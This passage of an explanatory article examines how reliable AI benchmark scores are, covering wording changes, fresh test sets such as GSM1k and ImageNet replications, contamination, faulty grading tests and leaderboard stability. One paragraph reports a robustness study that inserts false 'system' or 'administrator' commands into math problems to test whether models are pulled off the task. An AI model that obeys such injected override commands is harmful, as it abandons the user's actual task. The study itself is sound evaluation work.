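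$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54.$$

This model would score 97% on the original wording, 97% on average across the variants and 54% on the all-variants test, even though the original wording gave it no advantage.

The size of this effect depends on the number of variants per problem, which is uncertain here. The average of 20 covers all three benchmarks, and GSM8K problems had fewer variants than MMLU questions. Elsewhere, Thakur and colleagues write that their results use roughly 13 variants per problem. A model with a 93.4% chance of answering each version correctly would get the original and all 13 variants right about 38% of the time. Those two percentages match Phi-4's scores, so on this reading the lower score would not require any drop in average accuracy.

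In practice, mistakes are not independent, because some problems are hard in any wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K, with about eight paraphrases per problem. The model was right on 89.1% of wordings on average, and on every wording for 66.9% of problems. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have been right on every wording for only about 34% of problems, so the mistakes must have been concentrated on particular problems.

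If Phi-4's mistakes cluster in the same way, its average across the BenchDrift variants must be below 93.4%, so part of the fall to 38.2% reflects a real effect of the changes. Other BenchDrift results also suggest a real effect. When Thakur and colleagues used only one randomly chosen variant per problem, the marking switched between right and wrong on about a fifth of problems, averaged over the models. This figure involves no compounding, because each problem had only one variant. The average accuracy over all variants would show how much of the fall is real, but it cannot be worked out from the best-case and worst-case scores.

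Best-case scores have a similar problem, because someone who guesses separately on 20 versions of a four-option question will get at least one right 99.7% of the time. The high best-case scores on MMLU, from 89.6% to 97.0%, are therefore poor evidence that the models knew the answers. The best-case scores on GSM8K are better evidence, since guessing a number rarely works.

### Do better models depend more on the wording?

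Thakur and colleagues conclude that the scores of the best models on a benchmark depend most on wording. They subtract the share of problems a model gains through rewording from the share it loses, and find that this difference rises almost linearly with the original score. Much of that rise follows from how the measure is defined, because a model that scores 94.8% can gain at most 5.2 points and lose up to 94.8, while a model that scores 9% can lose at most 9.

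The last column of the table avoids this by giving losses as a share of the problems each model had solved. On that measure, the strongest models are the most stable. GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4 failed at least one variant of about 60% of the problems they had solved, compared with more than 90% for the three weakest models. The same pattern appears on MATH-Hard and, less clearly, on MMLU.

Even 60% is a lot, and some of it may come from faulty variants. Language models checked the variants and marked the answers, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well these models agree with human judgement. When they swapped in other language models, the share of problems on which a model lost a correct answer fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%, but the ranking of models by fragility barely changed. One odd judge is therefore unlikely to have produced the ranking, though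 different language models may make the same mistakes.

An all-variants score is very sensitive to such errors. If 2% of variants no longer had the original answer, a third of problems with 20 variants would contain at least one such variant. A model that answered every variant correctly would then score only 67%.

Splitting a problem into smaller questions did the most damage, turning 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones. In the published example, about the total thickness of four books, Phi-4 replies that there is not enough information. The printed excerpt of the variant asks about the books but omits their measurements. If the full variant also omits them, Phi-4's reply was correct.

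### Rewording also rescues wrong answers

Faghih and colleagues used rewordings closer to ordinary paraphrase. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to reword questions, giving it tips such as reordering the clauses or using a more formal tone. They discarded versions that shared too many words with the original or failed automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. They then gave the questions, drawn from two mathematics benchmarks and two factual knowledge benchmarks, to 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Qwen 3.

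Rewording the questions typically changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Individual answers were far less stable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 got 16.9% right in the original wording, and its most frequent answer across the wordings was also right 16.9% of the time. But based on the reported rates, about 22 of the 385 questions changed from right to wrong, and another 22 changed from wrong to right.

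Stronger models also lose some correct answers and gain others when questions are reworded, but fewer. On 970 GSM8K problems, GPT-4.1 lost about 17 correct answers and gained about 13 when scored on its most frequent result across the wordings instead of its result on the original, a net change of less than half a percentage point. A model can therefore get different questions right after rewording even when its average barely changes, as the first section's example of two scores of 900 suggested.

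Memorisation would not explain these gains, in which a new wording turns a wrong answer into a right one. Faghih and colleagues therefore argue that contamination cannot be the whole explanation for the effects of rewording, and that ordinary sensitivity to wording can look like contamination. Researchers often treat a loss of accuracy after rewording as a sign that a model was trained on the test, because a memorised answer might depend on the familiar wording.

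A list of questions that a model answered correctly and then failed after rewording does not show that it memorised them, since any model whose answers change with the wording will produce such a list. Questions that the model answered correctly only after rewording do not rule out memorisation either. It could have memorised 50 of 1,000 questions and still give inconsistent answers to the other 950.

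Contamination should instead produce more losses than gains when questions are reworded. On GSM8K, all 13 models averaged 3.3 to 6.4 points lower across wordings than on the original. Contamination could explain this, but so could a few percent of the paraphrases having changed the meaning of the question.

There is some evidence for the second explanation. Five people compared the paraphrases with the originals, and on GSM8K they agreed with the automatic check for 92.4% of the pairs. Agreement rose to about 97.7% when a second language model also had to approve each paraphrase. When GPT-5 was the second model, GPT-4.1-mini's usual result differed from its original one 1.4% of the time, down from 2.7%. The rate for the smallest Qwen 3 model stayed around 18%. Better paraphrases thus removed about half of the measured instability in the stronger model but none in the weaker one. Comparing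 scores on the public questions with scores on newly written ones, such as those in GSM1k, tests for contamination more directly.

### Asking differently, or just asking again

A model may also change its answer because it gave two answers nearly equal probability. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Thakur et al. and Faghih et al. both set it to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. This stops answers from varying between runs of the same prompt, but a slight change to the prompt can still change a borderline answer.

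Thakur and colleagues used the probabilities that a model gave to its own words as a rough measure of its confidence. When the model was given variants of questions it had answered correctly, 38.1% of the answers in the least confident group became wrong, compared with 18.5% in the most confident group. Uncertainty therefore explains only part of the effect.

A useful further control would be to ask the original question 20 times at an ordinary temperature and count how often the answer changes. If it changed as often as it does across 20 different wordings, the wording would not be responsible. Neither study makes this comparison, and Faghih and colleagues describe repeated sampling as a separate, complementary question.

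Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to any one paraphrase of a question as evidence of "latent" knowledge that the model fails to retrieve reliably. They tried to recover this knowledge by having models write their own paraphrases before answering. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but in most cases the models also abstained less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

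### Choosing the hardest variants

The results also depend on how the experimenter chooses the variants. GSM-Symbolic filled in its templates at random. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026; work done at Meta) instead searched the same templates for versions that would be hard for a given model.

To estimate difficulty, they first collected 200 variants of each template that the model had solved and recorded its internal activations, the numbers that a network computes while producing an answer. They then measured how far a new variant's activations lay from this group. A large distance usually meant that the model's working had gone wrong. The search changed one name or number at a time, kept the 16 versions with the greatest distances and repeated the process up to 15 times. After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B solved none of the remaining versions on the median template.

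The results depended heavily on how the variants were chosen. Compared with the original GSM8K problems, Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy fell by 2.2% on random variants and by 9.0% on those the search explored. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the falls were 9.7% and 17.6%. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell least under the search, by 2.3%. The search can change numbers as well as names, so some of the hard variants may simply involve harder arithmetic.

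Mondorf and colleagues argue that random sampling overstates robustness. Whether it does depends on the claim being tested. Random sampling is the right way to estimate a model's average performance over a template's variants, and a search for failures would bias that estimate. The search is an efficient way to test whether the model can solve every variant, since one failure refutes that claim. The 9.0% figure is not an error rate for any fixed population of questions, because a longer or better search could change it.

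Failures found this way are still useful to developers. When Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest third of its failures, its accuracy on variants of other templates rose from 69.3% to 83.0%. Training on the easiest third raised it to only 72.9%.

The same approach works for code. Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson (2023) built *Turbulence* from templates for programming tasks, each with a program that checks the solutions. They call the questions from one template a neighbourhood. A template might ask for a function that adds up the items between two positions in a list, with different positions in each version. Some older models solved almost every question in a neighbourhood but failed for particular values. A benchmark with one question per template would probably miss these failures, and would overstate them if it happened to use a failing value.

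### Has the problem shrunk in stronger models?

In the experiments by Faghih and colleagues, larger models were less sensitive to wording. On GSM8K, the most common result across wordings differed from the original result on 17.7% of problems for the smallest Qwen 3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 4.1% for the largest (32 billion). Writing out long reasoning before answering also made the models less sensitive. On about 150 problems from MATH-500, the largest model answered every wording correctly for 76.7% of problems without long reasoning and 93.6% with it.

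The gain from reasoning was much smaller on GSM8K, where the same model went from 67.9% to 71.1%. No model got every wording right on more than about 74% of these problems, although several scored above 95% on the originals. This ceiling could mean that a quarter of the problems have a wording that confuses even good models. Faulty paraphrases could also explain it, since all the models answered questions from the same set.

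*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) looks for the point at which models start to fail. It changes the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic in several ways, at up to five levels of severity. After automatic checks, 4,473 tests remained. The table gives scores for four models, with more severe changes counting more.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
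|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Spelling mistakes and other noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Layout | 99% | 95% | 81% | 73% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Padding with inessential detail | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

Paraphrases, noise, layout and extra text made almost no difference to o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, or to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The most interesting result is that irrelevant sentences had little effect on these two stronger models, because GSM-Symbolic's irrelevant clauses had greatly lowered scores on the same 100 problems. But the inserted text and the prompts were different, so the comparison does not measure how much models have improved.

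All four models did worse when conflicting instructions were added to the problem, such as a false command from a "system" or "administrator" to override the task. Golsefid counts the original answer as correct. That is reasonable if the addition is an attack, but a real administrator might expect the model to obey. The right answer then depends on who has authority over the model, which a mathematics problem does not specify.

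Golsefid also wrote questions with no valid answer, where the model should say so. The models flagged missing information at least 92% of the time. When a question rested on an impossible premise, the three models other than Phi-4-mini flagged it only 7% or 8% of the time and usually did the arithmetic and returned a number instead. The more capable o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o mini. These failures show that a model can be steady under paraphrase and still fail on a small change that alters the correct answer. They are not evidence of sensitivity to wording, because these questions no longer ask the same thing as the originals.

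*Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent in this group of studies. It varied the politeness, punctuation, length and form of factual questions, and reports that no model was consistently stable. But its main measures compare the text of two responses without checking whether either is correct. A model can therefore lose stability for answering "Paris" to one version and "The capital is Paris" to another, yet count as perfectly stable if it repeats the same false answer. The test also used only 16 prompts from each of six datasets.

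Together these results suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to ordinary rewording, at least on school mathematics. They do not show how much sensitivity remains in the leading models of late 2026, because the only study of the newest models did not measure correctness.

### The same question under a different test set-up

Besides the question, evaluators choose the instructions, any worked examples, the length limit on answers and the program that extracts the final answer. Changing these can move a score more than rewording the question does. Among older models, formatting changes alone moved accuracy on a single task by up to 76 points, according to 2024 work cited by Golsefid.

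On the original GSM8K wording, Qwen3-8B scored 48.0% in BenchDrift and 93.2% in the experiments by Faghih and colleagues. The two groups drew different samples of problems, but that cannot explain a gap of 45 points. Both also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the two groups' scores for each model differ by less than four points. The gap probably comes from how BenchDrift ran or marked Qwen3-8B in particular. The model's answers may have run past a length limit, leaving the judge no final answer to mark.

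Długosz and colleagues saw something similar when they changed the format of their worked examples. Meta-Llama-3-8B returned many empty answers, and its accuracy fell sharply. In an accuracy score, an empty answer counts as a failure at mathematics, even if the model only failed to follow the format.

Testing agents involves more choices, because agents need software, called a scaffold or harness, to give them tools, feed results back and control what stays in memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) that changing the scaffold alone moved some models' scores on a coding benchmark by more than ten points.

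A larger gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in memory. The foundation published both results on the same day, so the difference does not reflect progress over time.

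Both scores are valid. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which makes sense for comparing developers because every model gets the same support. The 99.9% is more relevant to someone who plans to use GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's memory features. Each test measures the model and its harness together, so a guarantee based on one combination does not automatically cover the other.

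### From variants to users

A user normally asks a question once, in one wording, so the chance of a wrong answer is an average across wordings, weighted by how often users choose each one. The experiments weight variants differently. BenchDrift includes more variants of the kinds that suit a problem, and LPDS favours variants that cause errors.

A different mix of wordings can change the average even if accuracy on each wording stays the same, as with the office's mix of routine and difficult questions. An experiment can measure accuracy on each wording, but the mix has to come from records of real use.

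Faghih and colleagues call their measurements conservative lower bounds on instability because real users' wording varies more than the paraphrases do. That reasoning holds for the all-wordings score, which cannot rise as the list of wordings grows, but not for the error rate. Real wordings could be easier on average than the experimenters' versions, and a user who gets a strange reply can ask again.

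These experiments also need questions with known right answers. Researchers can reword a school mathematics problem and still mark the result. This is harder with a vague request for advice, because a small change in wording may justify a different reply. Thakur and colleagues leave open-ended tasks for later work.

A single confirmed failure on a true paraphrase disproves the claim that a model will answer a question correctly however it is worded, but passing 20 variants does not prove it. To bound the failure rate from the passes, the evaluator has to specify a distribution of wordings and sample from it at random. Certificates over families of prompts rely on this method. The bound applies only to that distribution, which may not match how users write.

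## Freshly collected test sets: scores move, rankings mostly hold

A model trained on the original question may still have an advantage on a reworded version, because the underlying problem is the same. Researchers can remove that advantage by collecting new questions. Some repeat the procedure that produced the original test, to see whether models score similarly on new questions of the same kind. Others use different material, to see how broadly the results apply. Both groups run the same models on the old and new tests and compare the scores.

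If both tests were random samples from one population, and nobody had tuned a model on the old test, each model's two scores would differ only by sampling error. A larger gap means that developers had fitted their models to the old test, or that the collection procedure produced a different population the second time.

### ImageNet, made twice

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and competition over it drove much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for it. Like the original team, they searched Flickr for photographs and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to confirm the labels, and they chose pictures uploaded in a similar period to the originals. The new set had 10,000 images, ten per category. They also collected 2,000 new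 test images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table shows six of the more than 60 ImageNet models.

| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
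| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The Clopper–Pearson interval for the top model's original accuracy ran from 82.5% to 83.2%, but the model's accuracy on the new images was ten points below the bottom of that range. The researchers had tried carefully to sample the same population again but did not succeed, and the interval does not account for that kind of error.

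The order of the models barely changed. A straight line predicts the new accuracies well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%.$$

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let $S$ be the old test set, $D$ the population behind it, and $S'$ and $D'$ the new set and its population. For a model's error rate $L$ on each,

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

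Sampling error is at most about one point for 10,000 images at 95% confidence. If the advantage developers gained by tuning their models on the old test were the main cause of the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most years of tuning. They lost slightly less than the older ones, since the slope of the line is above 1. That leaves a difference between the two populations of images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot exclude a tuning advantage of the same size for every model.

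They also showed how easily the population can shift. They recorded the share of workers who agreed that each image belonged to its category, then drew three test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures and removed wrongly labelled images from each. On the set with the highest agreement (93% on average), models scored 2.1 points above their original accuracy. Models scored 3.2 points below it on the set with 85% agreement, and 11.8 points below it on the set with 73%, which is the one used in the table. Selecting more or less obvious pictures therefore moved the average score by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

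The 73% set was much harder than the original images, which is odd because agreement on the originals was about the same, at 71%. The matching may be partly responsible. Only about ten workers judged each new image, so some unclear pictures would have scored well by luck. Such pictures were probably more common among the Flickr candidates, because the original images had already passed one check and the candidates had not.

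### Why one score predicts another

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores could fall while the order survives. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier's accuracy is

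$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Undoing $\Phi$ puts accuracies on what statisticians call the probit scale, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On that scale, accuracies on any two such test sets lie on a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{orig}}) + v.$$

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, then $u = 1$ and $v$ is negative. With $v = -0.4$, a classifier that scored 90% on the old test would score 81% on the new one, and a classifier that scored 60% would score 44%. Their order stays the same, but the gap between them widens from 30 points to 37, which would also explain a slope above 1 in ordinary percentages. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration and don't claim that it is the true explanation.

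In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test how widely the pattern holds. They measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 when every model lies exactly on the line. $R^2$ was 0.996 for ImageNet and its replication. It was still 0.984 for satellite photographs, even though the new pictures came from later years and the score was for the worst-performing region of the world.

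The fit was much looser for photographs of wild animals taken by cameras in new locations. The $R^2$ was 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for those trained only on the animal photographs, which followed a different line. The relation nearly disappeared when models had to detect tumour tissue in images of samples from breast cancer patients. Models that scored 95% on samples from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on samples from a hospital they had not seen. The hospitals stained and imaged their samples differently. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

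The tissue result is evidence against the idea that each model has a single skill. Two models can do equally well at the familiar hospitals even if one relies on cell shape and the other partly on stain colour, and only a change of stain would reveal the difference.

Models that do better on familiar data can do worse on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that this can happen when the training data contains wrong labels and many features that have nothing to do with the right answer. For a simple linear classifier, they proved that the error on new data must be large under certain conditions.

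To predict accuracy from such a line, a user needs to know its slope and intercept. Estimating these normally takes labelled examples from the new source, and someone who has those can test the chosen model directly. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a method that avoids the need for these labels by measuring agreement, which is how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer. Across eight datasets, wherever accuracy on old and new data followed a tight line, agreement followed nearly the same one. Where the line for accuracy was loose, the line for agreement was too, which gives the user some warning that predictions may be unreliable. This pattern is empirical, and there is no proof that it holds for other datasets.

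Older theory guarantees that a model's accuracies on two distributions differ by at most the distance between the distributions, under a suitable definition of distance. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 95% accuracy on the old distribution could have anything from 65% to 100% on the new one. This bound always holds, but it is usually too wide to be useful. The fitted lines give precise predictions, though they hold only in some cases.

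### ImageNot, and the case for rankings

A replication of ImageNet keeps the categories, the photo site and the method of labelling, and any of these could explain why the models' ranking holds. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed all three in *ImageNot*. They chose 1,000 categories that do not overlap with ImageNet's and took 1,000 pictures for each from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images from the web. A program picked the pictures by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. The two datasets differ enough that a classifier could tell which one a picture came from 97% of the time.

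They then trained nine kinds of network from scratch on the new pictures, from AlexNet (2012) to recent designs. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the networks ranked in the same order on both datasets. The best network was also about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both, and a line fitted to all nine relative improvements had a slope of 1.01.

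Researchers who hope to find a particular ranking might keep tuning a network until it takes the rank they want. Salaudeen and Hardt guarded against this by setting the same tuning budget for every network in advance.

Hardt sees results like these as the scientific case for benchmarks. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls rankings their "primary scientific export". This evidence suggests that researchers competing on ImageNot would have picked the same winners and made much the same progress, even though many of its labels were wrong.

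This argument is strong for model designs but weaker for trained models, because the networks in the ImageNot experiment learned the new categories before the test. A hospital that buys a trained model usually uses it without retraining. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that test trained models on new data, and some of the results are discouraging. Salaudeen and Hardt cite ObjectNet, a test set with unusual backgrounds and camera angles, on which models trained on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 points. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet's categories by searching captions. Models trained on the original did significantly worse on the rebuilt version, in which pictures of the same category looked much less alike.

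Rankings are also less precise among networks with similar scores. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same networks on CIFAR-10, most of the best ones had overlapping error bars. They note that rankings in earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues did not fully carry over to several smaller and older datasets.

Faulty labels also make the top of a ranking less reliable. Freiesleben and Zezulka report an estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled the images and compared models' accuracy on the original and new labels. Among the weaker half of the models, those that did better on the original labels also did better on the new ones, but this relation was weaker among the stronger models. Several models already matched the new labels better than ImageNet's original labels did. Beyond that point, a model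 can raise its score on the original labels by reproducing their mistakes.

### The best of ten

Suppose an insurer tests ten models on a public benchmark, and they rank in the same order on its own claims. The best model makes an error on 12% of claims and the worst on 30%. The insurer can use the benchmark ranking to choose which model to try first, which is what Koyejo's compass is for. But if it can tolerate errors on only 2% of claims, it should deploy none of them, and it can't learn this from a ranking because a ranking doesn't include error rates on its claims.

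A ranking depends only on how models compare with each other, so if a new test is harder for all of them to a similar degree, every score falls but the order stays the same. Users still get the lower accuracy. On the new ImageNet images, PNASNet-Large slipped only from first to third, but its error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, so a business that had planned for 17 mistakes in every 100 pictures would have had to deal with 28.

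To certify the top-ranked model, the insurer could check the model's answers on a random sample of its own claims and calculate a bound on the error rate. Because of the public benchmark, it would not have to check the other nine models.

### New arithmetic for language models

The image classifiers in these experiments were mostly trained on the same known images. Language models differ in their training data, so a high rank could reflect better preparation for a particular test, as Hardt warns.

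Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for this by commissioning GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The problem writers each saw three GSM8K examples and worked without help from language models. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The team also matched GSM1k to GSM8K in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

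The table gives results for nine of the 63 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The last column comes from a second prompt with different worked examples and a different answer format. The changes are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
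| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 | −0.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Phi and Mistral families scored systematically better on the public test than on the new one, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of such a gap. Even the models whose scores dropped most could solve many of the new problems, so they had not merely memorised answers.

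The sampling margin on any single score change is about two to four points, and the change also depends on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 3 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K with the first prompt, but 6 points lower with the second. Its GSM8K score was 18.7% with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, probably because the scoring program could not extract its answers from the first format. The pattern across a family of models is therefore better evidence than one model's result.

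Most pairs of models with very different scores keep the same order on the new test. But Math-Shepherd, a model specialised for mathematics, ranked 12th of the 63 models on the public GSM8K and 20th on the new GSM1k. It scored three points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash on GSM8K but eight points lower on GSM1k. With the second prompt, it was again ahead on GSM8K and well behind on GSM1k. A developer who used the public ranking to choose between the two would have picked the model that scored lower on the new problems.

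GSM1k may also differ from GSM8K in difficulty. People asked to spot the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, but this test was too small to detect a modest difference. Zhang and colleagues also checked models built before GSM8K existed, but one of these, GPT-2 XL, scored below 1% on both sets and so could hardly have shown a gap. However, a difference in difficulty would move all models' scores in the same direction, so it cannot easily explain why Math-Shepherd's score fell while Gemini 1.5 Flash's did not.

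### Memorised answers and other practice

A model tends to assign higher probability to text it saw in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions and compared it with how much the model's accuracy fell from GSM8K to GSM1k. The two were only moderately related, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models were exceptions. Math-Shepherd's score dropped by seven points although it assigned the test questions comparatively low probability. It was trained with a reward model, a second network that scores steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems without showing the model the test questions. The Llemma models assigned the questions very high probability, and their published training data contain a few of them, but their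 scores hardly dropped. Developers can also bias a model towards a test by training it on similar exercises or by keeping whichever version scores best on the test.

Removing copies of the test from the training data would therefore not make a ranking fair. Hardt's essay instead proposes training every model a little further on the same practice material for the task, so that all are equally prepared, and then ranking them. This seems a good way to compare what models can learn. It is less useful to a customer, who will use the model without the extra training, and only someone with the access needed to train each model can do it.

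Many language-model leaderboards also combine scores from a large number of tasks into one ranking, which adds another source of instability. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average position over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads. Two weaker models then enter, finishing behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. B now leads, although neither A's nor B's performance has changed.

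| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the new entries | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, before the new entries | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, after the new entries | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, after the new entries | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt writes that adding weak models can reorder the top of popular leaderboards in this way, and that the problem gets worse as the tasks become more varied. He concludes that these leaderboards lack the stability of the ImageNet era.

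### When the answer key is wrong

Programming benchmarks have had problems with both training exposure and grading. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real software projects and grades models by running automatic tests on their code. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

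OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, so that percentage does not describe the whole benchmark. The percentage comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. Exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can tell from the total which effect is larger.

The two faults can also combine. For example, a test might accept only a function with a particular name that the task description never mentions. A good programmer would usually fail that test, while a model that had seen the published solution could pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might then indicate more exposure to published solutions.

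SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of this kind, has similar problems. In a second audit in 2026, OpenAI judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken. If the tests for all of those tasks rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 70%, and differences between models above that level would not reflect skill. Broken tests can also accept wrong solutions, so the true ceiling could be higher.

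### Keeping a test private, or renewing it

A test set protects against exposure only while it stays private. Scale AI, which created GSM1k, withheld its problems and promised to publish them by June 2025, or sooner if open models became good enough. But Zhang and colleagues could test commercial models only by sending the problems to the companies that run them. They believed the companies do not normally train on such data, but kept a few extra problems that no model had seen as a precaution.

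Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect the questions and have to trust the owner's quality checks. The owner could let independent auditors read the questions under a non-disclosure agreement, which would restore some of the scrutiny with a small risk of leaks.

Another option is to replace the questions regularly. Templates can produce new versions cheaply, but Zhang and colleagues object that these cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. Newly written questions cover more of that range but are more expensive. The people who wrote and checked GSM1k were paid about $180,000. Each new edition may also be easier or harder than the last, and the three ImageNet sets show how much scores can depend on a single choice in how a test set is built. A drop from 75% on last year's edition to 70% on this year's may be no evidence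 that a model has got worse.

Evaluators can distinguish harder questions from a lost advantage on the old ones by running the same unchanged models on every edition. If all the models' scores fall by a similar amount, the questions have probably become harder. If only some models' scores fall, those models may have had an advantage on the old questions, or they may be worse at whatever the new edition contains more of.

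## Studies of real use: from test score to outcome

Testing a model on new questions can show whether its score depended on the old ones, but the result is still a test score. A hospital wants its patients to get the right treatment, and a software team wants code it can keep. To find out whether a high score predicts these outcomes, researchers have to measure the outcomes too.

Construct validity is whether a test measures what people say it measures. A mathematics benchmark lacks it if models can score well by recalling published solutions. External validity is whether a result holds in other settings, such as a different hospital. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat external validity as part of construct validity, and assess the conclusion drawn from a score rather than the test itself.

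Scores used to choose a model for real use need consequential validity, which means that they reflect the consequences of the decisions people make with the model's help. In weather forecasting, for example, a model with a smaller average error could still be the worse choice for a coastal town if it misses more storms.

### The capabilities behind many scores

Psychologists assess construct validity partly by comparing tests with each other. Scores on two mathematics tests should agree closely (convergent validity), and more closely than either agrees with scores on a geography test (discriminant validity). If every test agrees equally well with every other, the scores give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

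*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, applies this idea to 4,395 open models and 19 multiple-choice tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The scores come from a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025, so the models are old. Models that did well on one task usually did well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks about recalling details from lists, but only 0.11 between a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars.

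Kearns assumes that a few hidden capabilities produce the scores. For model $j$, let $b_j$ be its list of 19 scores, $f_j$ its capabilities and $n_j$ its number of parameters. Then

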